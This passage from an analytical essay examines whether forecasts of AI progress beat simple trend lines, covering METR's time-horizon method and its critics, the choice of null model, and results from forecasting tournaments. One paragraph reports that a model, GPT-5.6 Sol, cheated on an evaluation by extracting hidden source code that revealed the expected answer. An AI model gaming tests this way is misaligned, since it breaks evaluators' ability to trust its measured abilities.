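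The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Collins cites, thinks the study was hard on the experts because the questions were difficult and the restricted answers gave no credit for knowing that an economy won't grow by a million per cent. Collins accepts this but replies that the experts should be compared with the extrapolation rules, and that they still did badly on that comparison. The experts may also have answered without much thought, since they had nothing at stake. However, the gap did not close on longer-range questions. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that even people who beat random guessing did no better than simple extrapolation when forecasting five years ahead.

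The longest record comes from Spyros Makridakis's forecasting competitions. In 1979, he and Michèle Hibon found that "no change", adjusted for the seasons, was 1.4% more accurate than the leading statistical method of the day. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) reports a different result for the fourth competition, held in 2018 with 100,000 series of past data. Sixteen entries beat the organisers' main benchmark, Comb, which averaged a few simple methods. The winner, which combined statistics with machine learning, had an error 9.4% lower than Comb's and 19.3% lower than that of seasonal "no change". All six entries that relied on machine learning alone lost to Comb, and the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far-reaching contributions to the theory and practice* reports that only one of them beat seasonal "no change".

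The next competition drew 5,507 teams, who forecast four weeks of sales at Walmart. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 48.4% of the teams beat a rule that repeats the last known figure, and 7.5% beat the best of the organisers' simple benchmarks. That benchmark therefore did better than most teams, but the best few did clearly better still, and the winner's error was 22.4% lower than the benchmark's.

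How much a forecaster can improve on a simple rule also depends on the field. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film revenue. But sports leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which leaves little to predict. AI progress has no similar balancing mechanism, so someone who understands it may be able to beat a simple rule by more. Still, evidence from other fields shows that expertise alone doesn't guarantee a better forecast than the rule, and that trusting the rule often works better than trusting an expert.

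### Bold against opinion and bold against the line

A forecast can be bold because most people think the outcome is unlikely, or because the outcome is unlikely given the trend and its usual scatter.

Suppose a benchmark score stands at 40 and has been rising by 15 points a year, so the trend would put it at 55 next year. Most forecasters think progress is about to stall. The table gives the probability of four forecasts according to common opinion and according to the trend. It also gives the gain in bits, over each, for someone who was certain of the forecast and right.

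| Forecast for next year | Probability: opinion | Probability: trend | Gain over opinion | Gain over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 | 20% | 70% | 2.3 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Below 50 | 70% | 15% | 0.5 bits | 2.7 bits |
| Above 60 | 10% | 15% | 3.3 bits | 2.7 bits |
| 60 or below | 90% | 85% | 0.2 bits | 0.2 bits |

The forecast of 50 to 60 only follows the trend, but most people would be surprised if it came true. The forecast of a stall departs from the trend but matches what most people already expect. "Above 60" is bold because it departs from the trend and would also surprise most people. "60 or below" is safe because it covers both the trend and the stall that most people expect.

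Following the trend when most people doubt it is therefore a real commitment. A forecaster who adopts the trend's probabilities gains an average of about 1 bit per question over common opinion if those probabilities are correct, and loses about 1.1 bits if common opinion is correct. Both figures hold whether or not the forecaster has any insight beyond the trend.

In spring 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed an expert panel whose median forecast for time horizons implied a sharp slowdown. Compared with that forecast, predicting that the trend would continue was bold.

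The gap between the trend line and opinion can be far wider. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) notes that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, their annual revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters admit there is "something silly" about this extrapolation, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, and they give it only some weight.

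Extrapolation can also support scepticism about rapid AI progress. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. He extrapolated from their answers and concluded that getting the rest of the way would take a century or longer.

A forecaster can be credited with defying prevailing opinion only if there is a record of that opinion from before the event, such as a market price or a survey median, because it is easy to misremember afterwards that everybody was sceptical. The credit also shrinks as more people come to expect the same outcome. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey for 2025 already expected rapid progress on FrontierMath, so forecasting it had become conventional.

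### What a fitted line rules out

A fitted line has plenty of content in Popper's sense. The forecast that a measure will double every seven months gives a value for every future date, so each new result can count against it.

Suppose a published band around the trend line contains 80% of new results if the trend is holding and 40% if it isn't. Each result inside the band doubles the odds that the trend is holding, and five in a row multiply them by 32. Each result outside the band cuts the odds to a third. This assumes the results are independent, so it probably overstates the evidence when a few companies produce most of the leading models.

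A trend line stays informative only if the forecaster doesn't refit it to the results it is judged against. In 2026 two members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because new models had continued the faster recent trend. Over a year, a 5.5-month doubling time implies growth of about 4.5 times and a 4-month one implies 8 times. Changing the estimate was the right response to the data, but a forecaster who refits the line after every result and shows only the newest version will always seem to have been right. Graders should compare each result with the line as it stood before that result came in.

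The same group, AI Futures Project, defends its method in *Beyond The Last Horizon*. It responds to the accusation that it relies too heavily on straight lines by saying that "a nice straight line is a great place for a forecast to start". The group asked experts and people with strong forecasting records to estimate how fast time horizons double and how long a horizon an AI needs to match the best human programmers. It allowed for faster growth, because AI might learn general skills for breaking up long projects or speed up AI research, and for slower growth, because the easy gains might run out. It also accounted for the delay between a company building a model and releasing it.

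A forecast is easier to criticise when it starts from a trend line. A reader who disagrees with the predicted date can find the step in the reasoning that they dispute, which is much harder when the forecaster's only explanation is experience.

### Breaks in the trend

The most serious objection is that a trend line doesn't explain why progress happens, so it can't be used to predict when progress is about to change. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI already does tolerably well, but a bad one for tasks it can't yet do. One of his examples is a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which doesn't include programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation.

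Erdil makes the same complaint about the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, 20% of work is exposed to AI and 23% of that is worth automating. A productivity gain of about 17.6% on the resulting 4.6% of all work gives roughly 0.8%. Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better versions of existing language models, but he expects AI to take on many tasks over ten years that the estimate leaves out.

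He instead estimates how hard a task is from the resources the human brain needs for it. He assumes that the computing power required to discover algorithms as good as the brain's could lie anywhere between what researchers have already used and an upper limit based on evolution, with equal chances for each tenfold step. This gives about a 20% chance of success by 2030, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. Such an estimate can cover abilities with no track record, but it depends heavily on where he sets the upper limit.

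Erdil is right that extrapolation has a limited scope. When every model scores close to zero on a test, there is no trend to extend. Extending a straight line through the early FrontierMath scores, which were barely above zero, could hardly have led to the 40% or so that models reached by the end of 2025. But in most of his examples of failure, people assumed that the kinds of task AI could do would stay fixed, rather than extending a measured rate of change. Those failures aren't evidence against extrapolating a measure that has changed steadily for years.

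An account of causes also does not guarantee a better forecast. The exchange-rate models included one, yet a forecast of "no change" was more accurate even when Meese and Rogoff gave the models the true future values of the causes.

Someone who extends a trend can allow for a break without knowing what would cause it, by using the rule that Dawid used for rainy days, (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a trend has held in six yearly checks out of six, the rule gives it a 7/8 (87.5%) chance of holding next year and a 7/12 (58%) chance of holding in all of the next five years. The rule is crude because it treats all years alike, but it makes a forecaster less confident about distant dates. Not knowing what would break a trend therefore doesn't justify following it for a decade without becoming any less certain.

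### Credit for choosing the line

The M5 competition suggests that people who forecast well by extending a line deserve credit for it, which critics can deny even while accepting that the line forecasts well. Each team had to pick one of its own sets of forecasts for the final ranking. Many had a set that would have beaten the rule of repeating the last figure, but picked a worse one. With the sets they picked, 48.4% of teams beat the rule, while 63.7% would have done so with their best set. Tetlock's experts could also have extended recent trends, and would have scored better if they had.

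Following trends deserves only limited credit, because trusting trends in general is a single decision, however many forecasts come from it. Suppose seven of ten trends last through the year. A forecaster who gives each a 70% chance of lasting is calibrated, but the forecasts have no resolution. To deserve more credit, the forecaster has to identify which trends are more likely to break.

The other complaint is that somebody had to choose the trend line. The reviewer in *Book review* (2006) could guess how Tetlock had turned inflation into a series of numbers for his statistical models, but not how he had done it for the end of apartheid. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes geopolitical forecasting as poorly suited to algorithms, because the data are hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable.

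Forecasters who follow the AI trend still have to choose which data to fit and what shape of curve to use. *Beyond The Last Horizon* extends METR's chart to the point where an AI can do a month of human work, about 167 working hours. A line through the data from 2019 to 2025 reaches that point in 2030, while a line through only the 2024 and 2025 data reaches it in 2027. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project agreed that exponential growth is much more common than faster-than-exponential growth, but still preferred a faster-than-exponential curve for this measure.

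This complaint weakens the one about credit. If choosing a line takes judgement, forecasters contribute something by choosing well and should be marked down for choosing badly. Graders can hold forecasters to their choice only if the forecasters published it in advance, including the measure, the starting date and the shape of the curve.

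## Which trend is the default

A forecaster's skill against the trend, and any credit for sticking to it, depend on which line counts as the trend. For example, outsiders have refitted METR's published time-horizon data many times, and the resulting lines put the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2026 anywhere from about 18 hours to more than 100.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the results become hours. Skilled contractors attempt the tasks against the clock, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one success in an hour and another in four hours make a two-hour task. A model then attempts each task six times. Its success rate falls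 as the tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the decline:

chance of success on a task of length *t* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls with length. Solving for *t* gives the formula that METR (2026) states in a note on its modelling assumptions:

horizon at success rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

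For the 80% horizon, the term in brackets is 1/4. If the 50% horizon *h* is 5 hours and β is 0.7, the 80% horizon is about 41 minutes, roughly a seventh as long.

Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, warns that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Extra successes on those tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 80% at a shorter task length.

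A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed reliably on some two-hour tasks and fail reliably on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR takes the models that were at the frontier when they came out and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against release date. This line represents exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR also tried a straight line in plain hours and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but the exponential fitted much better than either for models released between 2019 and March 2025. METR rejected a curve that levels off because it had seen no slowdown, and without one,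 tiny changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

### From seven months to less than four

METR first estimated in March 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports doubling times for both suites over three periods. The table projects the horizon at each doubling time, starting from 5 hours in late November 2025, roughly the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and ending thirteen months later, at the end of 2026.

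| Models fitted | Doubling time, old suite | Horizon at end of 2026 | Doubling time, new suite | Horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours | 197 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours | 89 days | 111 hours |

All six lines come from one organisation, one method and largely the same models. The highest forecast is more than five times the lowest.

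No model changed between the two suites, but the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. Between just two models, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 289 minutes on the old suite, doubling every 172 days, and from 3.5 to 320 minutes on the new suite, doubling every 151 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and so produce a slightly different trend. The full-period trend hardly changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

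METR's original estimate of the doubling time was seven months. The four-month figure that Newsroom America attributes to the original plot is close to the new suite's figure since 2023. METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months.

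Starting from 5 hours, rounded doubling times of seven, four and 3.6 months give about 18, 48 and 61 hours, respectively, at the end of 2026. The seven-month figure is rounded from 196 days, which is closer to six and a half months, and using that value raises the first result from 18 to 20 hours.

A forecaster can reasonably choose a recent window or a long one. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. AI companies have trained models heavily in those fields by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from whether its answers pass. If that training changed the rate, the years before it are a poor guide. But a recent window has few models in it. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, notes that METR's first report had already identified a possible speed-up, but from only six data points.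 The post estimates the new rate at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but expects a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January, two weeks before the new suite came out. Her median for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised the figure a little because she suspected that recent progress was faster.

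Her median of 24 hours implies a doubling time of about 5.7 months. That is an acceleration relative to the seven-month doubling trend, which reaches 18 hours, but a marked slowdown relative to the trends that reach 48 and 61 hours. It almost exactly matches the old suite's trend since 2023, so by that baseline her forecast was not unusual. The choice of trend will also affect how much credit the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gets for its own horizon forecast.

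Cotra changed her mind within seven weeks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours, while the three round-number lines projected between six and eight. The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three projections. Cotra didn't take the number literally and was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people longer than eight hours, and had solved four of them reliably. She thought agents were unlikely to still be failing half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. That implies a doubling every three months, about the pace of the fastest line in the table.

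Cotra also gave a reason to doubt that the same line could continue through such long tasks. A team can divide up a month-long software project much more usefully than an hour of debugging, and projects that take years are usually collections of shorter ones. If that is mostly true, agents that can do two weeks of work could keep making progress on projects of any size, and measured horizons could rise sharply. She thought dividing up projects probably wouldn't fully work, because somebody still has to hold the whole project in mind.

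Her worry about measurement was the first to come true. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that its existing tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software.

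The November update added much longer tasks, and Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. It is also close to 41 hours, the end-of-year projection from the new suite's trend since 2023.

### Four curves through the same points

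Everything so far assumes exponential growth. The statistician Jonas Moss tested that assumption in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2026. He treated METR's tasks like exam questions, estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. He then fitted four curves to the models' abilities over time: a straight line, which corresponds to METR's exponential; a quadratic, which bends upwards; a power law, which can bend either way; and a saturating curve, which levels off.

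All four curves fit held-out data about equally well, as measured by a form of the log score, but their forecasts for a horizon of 125 years differed widely. Moss chose that length because he associates it with the AI Futures Project's estimate of when an AI could do the work of human programmers.

| Curve | Average date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
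| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | |

A forecast of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2029 is on trend if the default is quadratic, two and a half years early if it is exponential, and far above trend if it saturates. The shape matters much less for short forecasts. The exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, only ten months after the quadratic, so results from 2026 do little to separate them. For a forecast one year ahead, the period used to fit the trend matters more than the shape.

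A METR researcher replied that the series goes back to 2019 and that the more sharply curved models would probably fit the early years badly. The researcher guessed that an exponential and a slightly faster power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted his models to all the data and found that his conclusions hardly changed. The older AI models add a visible kink to the trend, which no single smooth curve fits well, and he thought it was probably better to leave them out.

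The two sides also disagree about which period to use. METR's case for an exponential is strongest over the full period, although the trend has a kink in it. Moss's case for uncertainty is strongest over the recent period, which is too short to show much curvature. Assuming an exponential, he estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, which matches METR's estimate for the period since 2023.

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. This claim has held up less well. METR's researchers pointed out that their curve already accounts for that variation because they fit it to every attempt at every task, and Moss withdrew his description of their method. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician thought Moss's were too short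 because he had included tasks with no measured human time. Only 5 of the new suite's 31 longest tasks have a measured time, and the others have estimates.

### Whether the hours mean anything

On METR's chart, a doubling from three minutes to six minutes looks the same as one from three hours to six hours. Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two doublings represent the same amount of progress.

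METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allowed the relationship to be curved and found that it was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could do three-minute tasks therefore needed little improvement to do half-hour ones, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in task length. The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era.

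Both versions beat the baseline, a variant of METR's model, on all twelve measures when tested on tasks kept out of the fitting. The measures included the Brier and log scores under three ways of weighting the tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in horizons. They found that METR's estimates almost perfectly track a direct measure of each model's ability that involves no conversion into hours. METR's line is therefore better evidence of a steady rise in ability than of a steady rise in the hours of work that models can do. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond about 30 hours, where the suite they studied stops. If it flattens again between one week and one month, horizons will jump through that range even if the pace of AI research stays the same, and forecasts based on the old trend will be too low.

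Other critics have questioned the human completion times. METR treats each task's length as an exact number, although it often rests on a few attempts or on an estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

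An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope, so it does little harm to a forecast of growth. It matters a great deal to a forecast of a fixed level, such as 40 hours, and it also matters if the measurement method changes between the forecast and the result. A 10% error in the doubling time makes a substantial difference over a year. Starting from 5 hours, a doubling time of 4.4 months gives 39 hours after thirteen months, and one of 3.6 months gives 61.

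ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might affect the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer. The newest models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

A different measure can produce a very different trend from the same data. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that people also fail at long tasks, and defines the horizon as the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. In thirteen months, the first rate multiplies a horizon by about 115 and the second by less than four.

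### Horizons on real work

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks all of these trend lines are misleading about the work that people want done. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how their models perform on tasks inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares those figures with METR-style horizons that Naam inferred from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the same models at 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times the companies' figures. For the best model on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, while the companies' central estimates work out to about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

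Naam blames the way people build benchmarks, because a benchmark needs answers that a program can mark and so leaves out most of what makes real work messy. Other tests also suggest a gap between benchmarks and real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them held the top places on its index. Newsroom America relays that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from OpenAI's employees than on METR's original tasks, and that METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful.

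METR has never claimed that its horizons apply to whole jobs. It compares its tasks to work for a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project, and says they are much cleaner than most paid work. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a 33-fold gap is consistent with its expectations.

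Whether the gap is growing matters more to the choice of a default trend than how large it is. If real-work horizons stay at one thirty-third of benchmark horizons, both have the same doubling time, and real work is about five doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If he is right, real work has its own, slower trend, but the data cover only four months at one company, a shorter period than any that METR's critics have complained about.

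His critics have three other replies. The first is that the index may be a poor way to infer METR horizons, in which case some of the gap comes from the conversion. The second is that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies. Naam has hardly any data from Anthropic, because it hasn't published comparable figures, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's redacted assessment as showing that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before. The third is that some of the tasks people give AI may be impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than a fifth were, no model could have an 80% horizon at all. Benchmarks made up of tasks that people have completed don't have this problem.

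AI models show some sign of progress on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that the best models are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where a year earlier they were "clearly below the bar". Two grades are too few to establish a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. For now, forecasts of AI's performance at judgement-heavy work have no default trend to be compared with, and METR's trend is not a suitable substitute because it tracks something else.

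### Fixing the null model in advance

Graders have to choose their null model in advance, just as forecasters have to publish their trend line. Otherwise, a grader can make the same forecast look good or bad by later choosing a null model that it beat easily or one that it failed to beat.

Defining the null model starts with choosing a measure, and naming METR isn't enough. The null model needs a version of the task suite, a success rate, and a rule for handling changes to METR's methods. In 2026 alone, METR replaced its suite in January, corrected a fitting error in March, and published results that included much longer tasks in November. A null model stated in hours on one suite is not a fair baseline for a result on another unless somebody measures the same models on both and converts the figures.

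The grader also has to choose the unit of error beforehand, because the unit can change which forecast is closer. Suppose METR's figure for the end of 2026 is 40 hours. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours misses by 16 hours and the 61-hour trend line misses by 21, so Cotra's is closer. Measured in doublings, Cotra's misses by 0.74 and the trend line by 0.61, so the trend line is closer.

The default trend also depends on the window of data and the curve fitted to it. The window should have a reason that someone could state without seeing the result, such as the start of heavy spending on reinforcement learning. "Since 2024" is suspect if the person proposing it first looked at how other windows came out. The choice of curve makes little difference to a forecast for next year but an enormous difference to one for 2030. The 3.6-month figure came from METR's November data, so these rules forbid using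 it as the standard for a forecast made in January. However, the old suite's trend since 2024 happened to give the same rate, and anyone could have calculated it in January.

When people can't agree on a single line, they can use a mixture. The next table shows how Cotra's January forecast, which gave a 20% chance to a horizon above 40 hours, scores against the three old-suite lines available that month. It assumes results scatter around each line with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so about two thirds fall within a factor of 1.4 of it. The last row weights the three lines equally.

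| Null model | Its chance of more than 40 hours | Cotra's gain if it happens | Cotra's gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 (20 hours) | 2% | 3.1 bits | −0.3 bits |
| Trend since 2023 (26 hours) | 11% | 0.9 bits | −0.2 bits |
| Trend since 2024 (62 hours) | 90% | −2.2 bits | 3.0 bits |
| Equal mixture of the three | 34% | −0.8 bits | 0.3 bits |

The same forecast can receive anything from a large reward to a large penalty, depending on which trend line is the default. If the default is a mixture of the lines, the forecaster loses a little if progress is fast and gains a little if it isn't. That seems about right for someone who knew the lines disagreed and leaned towards the slower ones.

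A mixture also limits how much anyone can gain by arguing afterwards about which line to use. With equal weights, it gives the outcome at least a third of the probability that the best of the three lines gave it, so it scores at most log₂(3), or 1.58 bits, worse than that line. If the grader updates the weights by Bayes' rule as results come in, the same limit applies to the total score over a series of forecasts. Even after fifty questions, a critic who picks the best line in hindsight can change the null model's total by at most 1.58 bits.

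## Whether forecasters have beaten simple rules on AI progress

Forecasters have usually beaten a forecast of "no change" on AI benchmarks, which is easy because the field moves so fast. No contest so far has shown that they can beat a forecast that extends the trend.

In one early contest, forecasters came closer than a simple trend extrapolation, but both were far too low. In 2021, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. One topic was MATH, a benchmark of school mathematics competition problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The benchmark's creators had calculated that if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, far more than anyone could build. The forecasters' median was about 13% for June 2022 and a little over 50%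 for 2025. The best score on 30 June 2022 was 50%. The forecasters did better on MATH the following year, when the result fell inside their range, but for the second year running they were much too low on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accuracy and reasoning that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

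By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants with two algorithms, one that repeated the current value and one that extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either algorithm. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that this median beat the first algorithm and no evidence that it beat the second.

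The participants had some relevant knowledge, since a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives two reasons why the algorithms did so well. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and many others were about quantities that change slowly.

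When events are unlikely and the contest is short, a rule that always predicts "no" will often outscore a calibrated forecaster. Suppose ten independent events each have a 3% chance of happening. The forecaster says 3% every time and the rule says 0%. There is a 74% chance that none of the ten happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0009. The forecaster has the better expected score only because it does better when at least one event happens.

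For slow-moving quantities, the participants often expected changes that did not happen. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

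The participants made the opposite mistake on AI. The table shows the average probability each of the two groups gave to what happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
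| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' figure for the Olympiad is close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. Multiplying each group's four probabilities together gives the experts a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 over the superforecasters, or 6 bits. That overstates the evidence, because the same advances in language models drove all four results. Still, the experts were clearly less wrong about AI, a difference hidden in the overall results, where the two groups were almost equally accurate.

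The overall results also don't show how well the algorithms did on AI. "No change" must have done badly on these four questions, since it predicted that benchmark scores would stay at their 2022 levels and that no AI would win gold. Anyone who forecast some progress came closer.

The trend rule is harder to judge because there was no series of Olympiad medals to extend, and the MATH score had just jumped from 6.9% to 50% in a year. A straight line through those two points passes 100% before the end of 2023. To apply the rule, the organisers would need to choose a curve that levels off, and that choice would largely determine the forecast.

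An algorithm can win such a tournament even if it forecasts AI worse than the experts do. Suppose 34 of the 38 questions concern slow-moving quantities, and the algorithm misses each by 1 unit and a forecaster by 1.5. On the other four, about AI, the algorithm misses each by 10 and the forecaster by 7. The algorithm's errors add up to 74 and the forecaster's to 79, so the algorithm wins, although the forecaster's errors on AI are 30% smaller. The tournament is therefore good evidence that experts struggle to beat simple rules on a broad mixture of topics, but weak evidence about AI.

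### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey covered a single year and dealt almost entirely with AI. Most of the 421 respondents found it through posts on X or the AI Digest newsletter. About three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI considers the respondents more optimistic about rapid near-term progress than almost anyone else.

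OpenAI announced o3 shortly before the end of 2024, while people were still answering, and the model raised several of the records. In the table, "no change" means the record as it stood after o3, which is also the reference for the skill scores.

| Question | Error of "no change" | Error of the median forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.52 | 0.03 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.2 points | 7.1 points | 23% |
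| Cybench | 47 points | 20 points | 57% |
| OSWorld | 48.1 points | 12.6 points | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 16.7 points | 0.7 points | 96% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $25.7 billion | $14.4 billion | 44% |
| Share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.25 points | 1.4 points | −461% |

The median forecast beat "no change" on all five benchmarks. On the four scored in percentages, its errors total about 40 points, compared with 121 for "no change", which is a skill of 67%.

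These figures are less reliable than they look. Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which nobody tested, might have scored higher. Many people forecast SWE-bench Verified when the survey still listed a record of 55%. With 55% as the baseline, a forecast of "no change" missed by 25.9 points, and the median forecast's skill was 73% instead of 23%.

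The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards, when the record had risen from 2% to about 24%. These errors offset each other, so the combined median was within a point of the result. Against a "no change" forecast based on the record when each group answered, the early group's skill was about 22% and the late group's about 40%, both far below the 96% in the table.

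### Whether a trend would have done better in 2025

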